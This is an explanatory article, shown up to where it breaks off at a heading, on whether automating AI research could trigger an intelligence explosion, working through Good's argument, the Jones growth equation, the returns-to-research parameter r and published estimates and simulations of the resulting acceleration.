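# Whether an intelligence explosion is plausible: returns to AI research and the timing of superintelligence

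## The idea of AI that speeds up its own development

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) require the acceleration to compress years of advances into months or less. The idea matters mostly because it could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes that a superintelligent system would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

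For half a century this idea was a thought experiment. It is now a practical question because AI systems do much of the daily work at the companies that develop them. Anthropic, one of those companies, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Whether help of this kind could grow into an intelligence explosion depends largely on the returns to research, meaning whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next one more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down.

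### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, sketched the idea in a lecture. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined people putting a good enough machine to work on the design of a better one, and expected an "explosion" from that point on. The version that later writers cite is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in five steps, the fourth of which Good left for the reader to supply:

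1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can. If humans designed it, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the step repeats.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

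If such a machine could exist, there is little to dispute in the first three steps. The argument is weakest between the fourth and the fifth. A better designer may well produce a better successor, but an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink or slow down, and Good gave no reason why they wouldn't.

Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker might manage only a 5% improvement in its successor, which might manage 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would be more intelligent than the one before, as Good said, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper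 limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

Chalmers thinks that a more modest form of the argument still works. The thesis does not have to hold for all possible minds or forever, since a hundred or so steps might be enough to reach superintelligence. The argument needs a skill that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that skill and the abilities people care about. It does not need a single quantity called intelligence. The link can be weak, so a machine might become extraordinarily good at improving AI software but gain much less in other abilities, such as practical wisdom.

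Economists have since raised the same doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it need not if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something AI cannot supply.

### Feedback without an explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help in turn. People use the term in incompatible ways. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in 2026 that some people apply it to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. Anthropic uses the third definition and so says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The philosopher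 Toby Ord uses the first in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. The broad definition is more convenient because it allows that recursive self-improvement is already happening and leaves open whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Feedback loops are common, and most never run away. Better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, for example, but this has not caused an explosion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference between feedback that levels off and feedback that runs away with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms, so the pile had a feedback loop from the start. Fermi withdrew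 a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and at each stage but the last the neutron level rose for a while and then levelled off. At the last stage, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar threshold to AI. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they weaken. Observers cannot infer this number from the current speed of progress, because AI can improve quickly for other reasons while the feedback is weak, and the feedback can cross the threshold before progress visibly accelerates.

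### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve because developers use more computing power, better software and more or better data. Computing power has grown fastest and most visibly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software has also improved. They report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a gain of roughly two and a half times a year, in addition to the gains from extra chips.

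Data is harder to separate out. Developers long relied on internet text and examples from human experts. More recently, in mathematics and programming, models have attempted problems and learned from the attempts that succeed. Chan and colleagues therefore count better training data of this kind among the advances in software, along with algorithms, code and the organisation of research.

AI could in principle speed up all of this, but some parts more quickly than others. When an AI system finds a better training method or a more efficient way to run a model, its developer can use the improvement almost at once, including to search for the next one. A better chip design has to be manufactured, and new factories take years to build. According to Ord, rewriting the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools can take seconds, improving the main stage of a model's training takes months,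 and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Most of the debate therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays the same.

The fastest route, through software, may also be the least likely to sustain an acceleration by itself. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production, where robots would build the factories. These estimates assume that people don't choose to slow progress down. Chip production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots would raise output further. These are rough judgements in a research note, but they suggest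 that the slower hardware routes could still sustain an acceleration if the software route does not.

### Returns to research and the path of progress

Returns to research are the gains in software quality from additional research effort. Software quality is the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computing power yields. The measure of effort is all the research done on the software so far, because today's software builds on past work. Returns are constant if doubling this total doubles software quality, increasing if quality more than doubles, and diminishing if it less than doubles.

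The speed of progress also depends on how quickly research effort accumulates. With human researchers, effort grows as companies hire. After full automation, the point at which AI can do every task in AI research that humans do now, better software also increases research effort. If a software advance halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

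In an example with invented numbers, a company has chips that run 1,000 AI researchers. The first doubling of software quality takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, so they finish it in 12 months. With the improved software, the same chips run 2,000 researchers after the first doubling and 4,000 after the second. The three rows of the table differ only in how much more work each doubling takes than the last. The work triples each time in the first row, doubles in the second, and rises by half in the third.

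| Returns to research | Work for doublings 1, 2 and 3 (researcher-years) | AI researchers at work | Time for doublings 1, 2 and 3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 1,000; 3,000; 9,000 | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 12; 18; 27 |
| Constant | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 12; 12; 12 |
| Increasing | 1,000; 1,500; 2,250 | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 12; 9; 6.75 |

Improvements become harder to find in every row, including the last. "Increasing returns" means only that the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Small differences also compound, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take just under four years with increasing returns, ten years with constant returns, and about 113 years with diminishing returns.

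In the middle row, where returns are constant, AI researchers double software quality every 12 months, which is exponential growth. The AI being improved also does the research, so each gain enlarges the workforce in proportion. Ord compares this to an animal population that adds new members in proportion to its present size. With a fixed staff of 1,000 humans, the same returns would raise software quality in a straight line, and the three doublings would take one, two and four years. This row is the easiest to misjudge because constant returns are often called linear, meaning that twice the effort produces twice the result, and the word suggests slow and steady progress.

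So linear returns to AI research are not a reason to expect slow progress. Exponential growth is not enough to show an explosion, which requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. Even increasing returns do not shorten the doublings without the feedback. A fixed human staff working through the last row would need 12, 18 and 27 months for successive doublings, the same lengthening times that diminishing returns produce with AI researchers.

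The example assumes that doubling software quality always doubles the effective workforce. That is reasonable when the gain comes from running the same AI with less computing power. When the gain is a more capable AI, the company has better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in quality is worth. A single brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The example also ignores the computing power that experiments use. Researchers usually express their estimates of the real balance as a single number, r, which is above 1 when returns are increasing.

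### Questions that people run together

Whether an explosion would happen once AI does the research depends on the returns to research, and when it would start depends on how soon AI can do that research. These two questions are independent. One person might be sure that returns are increasing but expect full automation in fifty years, while another might expect automation next year but think the gains would fade. Chalmers notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The failure of that forecast counts against Good's timing but not against his argument for an explosion.

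An intelligence explosion could stop short of superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues point out that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears some limit. That limit could come from physics, but Ord notes that it could come much earlier, from the type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available data. Superintelligence could also arrive through many more years of ordinary progress, without an explosion. Replacing a small human staff with a huge artificial one could make research much faster in a single jump, but this differs from sustained acceleration because diminishing returns could then slow research down again.

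Whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous depends mainly on what the resulting systems aim at and who controls them. Yudkowsky takes the danger very seriously, but he insists that fast self-improvement is neither necessarily bad nor necessarily good, and he asks people to settle the question of returns separately from the question of danger. Otherwise the discussion goes in circles. For example, someone says that an explosion would not matter because regulators would prevent it. When asked whether regulators could do so, the same person replies that it would not matter if regulators failed, because an explosion is impossible.

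Researchers hold three main positions on the returns to AI research. Some think that once AI does all AI research, each advance will enlarge the artificial workforce by more than it raises the difficulty of the next, so progress will accelerate until it nears a distant limit. Others think that improvements will become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, so any burst of progress from automation will fade. An intermediate view is that AI research will speed up a great deal and then settle at a new, faster pace, because training runs, experiments and other slow steps set a minimum time for each round of improvement.

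## The growth equation that both sides use

The three positions differ mostly over numbers, because the people who try to calculate the outcome start from the same equation. Economists developed it to explain economic growth. It relates how fast a technology improves to how many people are working on it and how far it has already come. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) both use it, although Epoch AI, a research group, sees no strong evidence for a software-driven intelligence explosion, while Forethought, a research organisation, considers one fairly likely once AI does all AI research.

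### Jones's equation

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. Applied to AI software, the core of that model is:

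dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The sign ^ means "to the power of", and the symbols have these meanings:

- A is software quality, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is how much the pace of progress rises when research labour rises.
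- β (beta) is how quickly further improvements become harder to find as software quality rises.

If lambda is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If lambda is 0.7, they make progress only about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7), because some of them duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating.

The role of beta is easier to see in the growth rate, which is the improvement as a fraction of the current level. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

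growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the staff L is fixed and beta is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. If beta is 1, the staff adds the same amount to A every month, so the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

Beta combines two opposite effects, which *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes using the symbol φ for 1 − β. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, but researchers may also find the obvious ideas first, so that each discovery makes the next one harder, as each catch does in a pond stocked with only 100 fish. When beta is below 1, the first effect is stronger and each researcher adds more in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, while the second effect is stronger when beta is above 1. In both cases the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays the same, so steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers.

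This gives a way to learn about lambda and beta from history. Growth is steady when L^λ and A^β rise equally fast, which happens when lambda times the growth rate of labour equals beta times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ ÷ β

The ratio on the right is r, the returns to research effort. If a field's workforce grows by 10% a year while its software steadily improves by 20% a year, r is about 2. Forethought describes r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The two definitions are equivalent when growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues also measure returns by comparing growth rates, but they count both labour and computing power as research effort.

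### From human to AI researchers

If the stock of chips stays fixed after full automation and each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce, research labour is proportional to software quality. So L = k × A, where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

1. Put k × A in place of L: dA/dt = δ × (k × A)^λ × A^(1 − β).
2. Collect the powers of A, and merge the constants into a single constant c: dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).
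3. Divide by A to obtain the growth rate: growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

If lambda is larger than beta (r is above 1), the exponent in the last line is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal (r is 1), the growth rate stays constant, and if lambda is smaller (r is below 1), it falls.

The same result follows from comparing one doubling with the next. After software quality has doubled, a workforce of unchanged size would need 2^β times as long to double it again. But the AI workforce has doubled too, so it works 2^λ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β ÷ 2^λ times as long as the one before. In the earlier example of the company with 1,000 AI researchers, λ was 1 in every case, and β was about 1.58 for diminishing returns, 1 for constant returns and 0.58 for increasing returns.

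The constant c has no effect on whether progress accelerates. A company that doubled its chips overnight would speed up its research by a factor of 2^λ, but this one-off increase would not turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

The assumption that labour is proportional to A matters more. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) relaxes it by letting the effective number of AI researchers grow as A raised to some constant power. The condition then becomes that r times this power is above 1. If r is 1.39, for example, a doubling of software quality has to enlarge the effective workforce by about 65%, not 100%. Cunningham and colleagues split the power into two factors: how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient, and how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. Progress sustains its own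 acceleration if the product of these factors and the returns to research is above 1.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly the pace could rise. They set lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency now takes to double through software improvements alone.

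With these values, each doubling would take a workforce of fixed size 2^1.01, or 2.01, times as long as the one before. The growing AI workforce works 2^1.40, or 2.64, times as fast after each doubling. Dividing 2.01 by 2.64 gives 0.76, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6.

The pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.31 with each doubling, so it takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to increase tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

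The arithmetic is right, and the rounding hardly matters, since the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 17.1 months and the ninth doubling ends after 17.3. Chan and colleagues also treat 4.5 months as the full length of the first doubling, which matters slightly more because progress would already be accelerating during it. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the pace at the start, the first doubling takes just under four months and the tenfold speed-up comes after about 15 months.

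The table compares this calculation with four variants. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nine doublings improve software quality 512-fold.

| Lambda | Beta | r | Lambda minus beta | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for nine doublings | Months until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 | 17 |
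| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 40.5 | never |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | −0.2 | 115% | 75 | never |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 82% | 21 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.195 | 87% | 25 | 32 |

In the first three rows, only lambda changes. When it equals beta, the pace stays constant and the nine doublings take about 40 months. When it is 0.2 below beta, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the nine take about 75 months, more than four times as long as in the first row. An observer who saw only the first doubling could not tell these cases apart. The second doubling would take 3.4, 4.5 or 5.2 months, and random variation in research could easily hide those differences.

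All these times scale with the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. The 700-fold gain in training efficiency since GPT-2 corresponds to a doubling about every nine months. At that slower starting pace, the tenfold speed-up in the first row would take almost three years. The first doubling could also be shorter, because full automation would suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Forethought guesses that it would take a month or two. If it took one month, a further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

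An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but progress can still be very rapid for a year if it starts fast enough. Forethought considers a case in which AI can already do all AI research, the first doubling of software takes one month, and r is 0.7. Each doubling would then take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

If r stays above 1, the equation implies that the doublings of software quality shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, the pace of progress would be twice its starting value after 9.5 months, ten times after 17.1 and a hundred times after 18.8. Software quality would become infinite after 19 months.

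This is a mathematical singularity, where a quantity in a model becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and treats it as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. The equation could still be useful until then, because growth near the singularity is so fast that a model accurate for only a year or two might describe a very large range of AI capability.

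### The same returns at different speeds

Progress accelerates more slowly in the last two rows of the table than in the first, even though r is the same. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between lambda and beta determines how quickly the acceleration builds up. Halving both numbers, from 1.40 and 1.01 to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves their ratio unchanged but halves the difference between them. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, instead of 76%. The pace rises tenfold after 17 doublings instead of 8.5, which takes about 32 months instead of 17.

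Historical data constrain r, the ratio of lambda to beta, much more tightly than they constrain lambda and beta separately. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for software efficiency, so they assumed that the rate had been constant. If growth was steady, every pair of values with the same ratio fits the growth rates equally well. Someone who accepts the estimate of r therefore still has little reason to prefer 17 months to 32.

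A lambda of 1.40 also looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. That is possible, but Ord takes 1 to be the maximum, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a reason why additional researchers bring diminishing returns. The estimates of lambda and beta come from the same data, so a lower lambda would normally require a lower beta as well. It would therefore be a mistake to lower lambda to 1 and leave beta at 1.01, which would put r just below 1 and eliminate the acceleration. If lambda is 1 and r stays at 1.39, beta is 0.72 and progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

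The sources use the letter r for two different quantities. Chan and colleagues, Epoch AI and Forethought use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is the power to which A is raised in the feedback equation. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for accelerating progress. When λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, they are also almost equal, at 1.386 and 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. When λ is 0.70 and β is 0.505, the returns to research effort are still 1.386 but the growth exponent is 1.195. Putting one paper's value of r into another's formula could therefore give the right answer on whether progress accelerates but the wrong one on how fast.

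### What the equation leaves out

The derivation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Epoch AI warns that the simple model therefore overstates the case for an explosion, unless better software greatly reduces the computing power that experiments need. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would less than double research effort, which has the same effect as a lower lambda. If thinking counted for only half of research effort, a lambda of 1.40 would in effect fall to 0.70, which is below a beta of 1.01, and progress would gradually slow.

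Making labour proportional to A also requires full automation. If people must still do some tasks, a larger AI workforce speeds up only the others, and the human tasks can limit overall progress.

The equation also leaves out the delay between finding an improvement and using it. In the equation, an improvement helps with the next one as soon as someone finds it, but developers must first build it into a new system, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes only 16 days. Whether progress could become that fast depends partly on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor.

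The equation also doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that, with enough researchers, it allows unlimited progress in five minutes, although some discoveries have to come after others and experiments take time. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current state of the software limits how much extra researchers can add, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are harder to estimate. Economists have tested the original equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be many times faster, so the equation might fail there even if it describes the past well.

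Lambda and beta may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. The improvements help a great deal at first, but even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the system would still need half of its original amount. Overall efficiency could therefore at most double, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some components also have low limits. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double the code's speed.

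Some omissions make the equation too pessimistic about acceleration. Companies would probably keep buying chips after full automation, which would enlarge the AI workforce beyond what better software alone allows. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could make their successors more intelligent, not just more numerous, whenever that helped more.

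However high r is at first, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can improve only so far on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought notes that r would be zero at the physical limit, where further research would achieve nothing. It sees no good reason to expect this limit to lie just above the first systems that can do all AI research, since humans are probably not close to the most intelligent beings possible. Still, nobody knows how far away the limit is, and the slower the acceleration, the more software must improve before the pace rises dramatically. With a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, r would have to hold steady while software improved about 370-fold for the pace to rise tenfold. With a lambda of 0.70 and a beta of 0.505, the required improvement would be more than 130,000-fold.

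## The case that automated research would accelerate itself

The growth equation gives the condition for progress to accelerate, but doesn't show whether AI research meets it. The older arguments that it does are about minds in general, and depend on how much better a more intelligent designer would be at designing. Since 2025, researchers have argued mainly from the way companies build AI, estimating how many automated researchers a company could run and how much they would speed up research.

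### Arguments from minds in general

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but doubts that they would be steep. Among humans, fairly small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker might therefore improve its successor by much more than 10%. This is weak evidence, since Turing also had training, colleagues and good timing, and one famous success is a poor guide to the average return on a more able designer.

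Chalmers adds that modest gains in intelligence could still have dramatic effects if machines also became faster. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In calendar time, the first design takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so the whole series would take less than four years. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so most of the improvement would be in speed. The example assumes that each doubling of speed takes the same amount of thought as the last, meaning that beta is zero and improvements never become harder to find. The history of computer hardware contradicts this assumption. Chan and colleagues list hardware among the fields that have needed many more researchers just to maintain the same rate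 of progress.

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. A pessimist might expect ability to rise only with the logarithm of the work invested. On that view, 1,000 units of work might raise ability by 6.908 units. Reinvesting that gain would raise the total to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

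According to Yudkowsky, the fossil record does not show that gains in intelligence became much harder for evolution to produce. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains also grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, even though the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had quickly stopped being useful, natural selection would have favoured smaller brains as brains became more efficient. Yudkowsky infers that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional brain tissue more valuable.

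Evolution improved brains from the outside, under fairly steady pressure, whereas a mind that redesigned itself would become better at the task with each success. Yudkowsky therefore predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a system either stalls without outside help or improves explosively, and outcomes in between are unlikely.

Even at face value, this evidence supports only a weaker conclusion in the growth equation, that r is at or somewhat above the threshold of 1. Yudkowsky describes the returns to evolution's efforts as linear or moderately better than linear, and linear returns correspond to an r of 1. He also calls the comparison of time intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and notes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. The difficulty of improving a brain by evolution is almost certainly different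 from that of improving software by engineering. The fossil record is a good reason to reject the logarithmic picture, but it isn't enough to determine whether r for AI software is 0.8 or 1.4.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in the book *Superintelligence*, expressed the same problem as a ratio, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

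Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the growth equation, optimisation power corresponds to δ × L^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β − 1).

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort applied to improving a system's intelligence, to rise sharply once the system does most of that work itself. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Faster than exponential growth then requires recalcitrance to fall. It falls whenever beta, which measures how quickly successive doublings of intelligence get harder, is below 1, so it can fall even if each doubling is harder than the last.

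*Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast transition to superintelligence weak. The main reasons to expect low recalcitrance are that a new system might find large stocks of unused chips and written material to exploit at once. Each would give a single boost, and developers seem likely to have used them up already. The argument must then rest on a huge increase in optimisation power, which the recent work tries to measure.

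### How many researchers a company could run

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought starts from the fact that training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the same chips can run a great many copies once training ends. They estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands for the models of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. As soon as each copy could do the work of a top researcher, the research workforce would become enormous. The larger workforce would first make progress jump to a faster pace, and r would then determine whether the pace kept rising.

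Forethought estimates that r is between about 0.5 and 2 when the stock of chips is fixed, so it considers sustained acceleration likely but far from certain. Because r must eventually fall as software runs out of room to improve, it is more likely to be above 1 at full automation if automation comes soon. Someone who expects early automation therefore has slightly more reason to expect an explosion, although the two questions are otherwise separate.

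One obstacle is that developers need months to train each new system. Forethought replies that they could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more capable. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that each run could be shorter than the last. AI researchers could also save computing power by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

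Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from how much text a company's chips can produce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that output as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

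The weakest step is treating half a million tokens as a day of research. The benchmark figure counts how much the models wrote, whether or not they achieved what a researcher would in a day. Chan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the AI systems are already as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. But the first systems to match experts may do so by thinking for much longer. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, so 10 million AI systems would do the work of only a few thousand experts. If expert-level work took 1,000 times as many tokens as the benchmark suggests, the range would shrink to between 2,000 and 200,000 researchers, and the lower figure is no larger than a leading company's current staff. The estimate also assumes that all tokens go to research and none to paying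 customers.

Such a shortfall might not last long. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates a thousandfold shortfall would disappear in one to three years, or somewhat longer if the stock of chips stayed fixed, since cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall. The estimate is therefore a better guide to the workforce a few years after AI matches human experts than when it first does.

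### Simulating the acceleration

Even a huge workforce might produce only a brief or modest acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation by Davidson and Houlden of what would happen after full automation if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Each run draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a range and calculates how software would improve. Three of the four quantities in the table largely determine the result, and the fourth affects how quickly the pace of improvement changes.

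| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to extra researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation, relative to its pace between 2020 and 2024. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up when asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about its sources one by one. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Forethought chose a lower median estimate, eightfold, because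 weaker AI systems would probably have made many of the easiest improvements before full automation.

Forethought gets its median r of 1.2 by starting from a published estimate of 1.4 and making several large adjustments, some upward and some downward. In the simulation, r falls each time software quality doubles, and it reaches zero when software quality reaches its limit.

Estimating the distance to that limit involves the most guesswork. Forethought assumes that training the first system able to automate AI research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, so matching the brain's efficiency would improve software by that factor. The brain itself is probably far from the limit. For instance, it learns from little data for its size, and a researcher spends much of life learning things unrelated to research. Forethought estimates that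 possible gains of this kind add 4 to 14 further factors of ten, then cuts the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems too high. With the uncertainty in the comparison to the brain, the total is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. AI developers have recently gained about one factor of ten a year from chips and software together, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

The last row of the table gives lambda, reduced to account for the fixed computing power available for experiments. A value of 0.3 means that ten times as many researchers would only double the pace. The uncertain exchange rate between tokens and research days therefore matters less. Chan and colleagues' upper estimate of the workforce is 100 times their lower one, but this difference would change the pace only about fourfold. Likewise, a workforce thousands of times as large would speed up research by a much smaller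 factor.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. For comparison, Forethought notes that about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to chips, which do not improve in the simulation, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

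These probabilities are weaker evidence of self-acceleration than they appear to be. Software would have to improve six times as fast as it did recently to deliver three years of progress in one. The simulation treats each doubling within the range of initial speed-ups as equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 has the same chance as one between 4 and 8. This gives the initial speed-up about a 60% chance of exceeding 6. The last column of the table below shows the results if the pace jumped at full automation and then stayed constant, with no limit on software.

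| Outcome | Simulation | Initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the initial jump alone gives almost the same results as the whole simulation, because the cases in which progress speeds up further roughly cancel out those in which it slows down or nears the limit. With the median values, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. The feedback matters much more over four months, because it can produce short bursts that are far faster than the initial jump. The 60% figure therefore depends much more on the eightfold jump than on r being above 1, and someone who doubts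 the jump should reject the figure even if r is high.

### The objection of false precision

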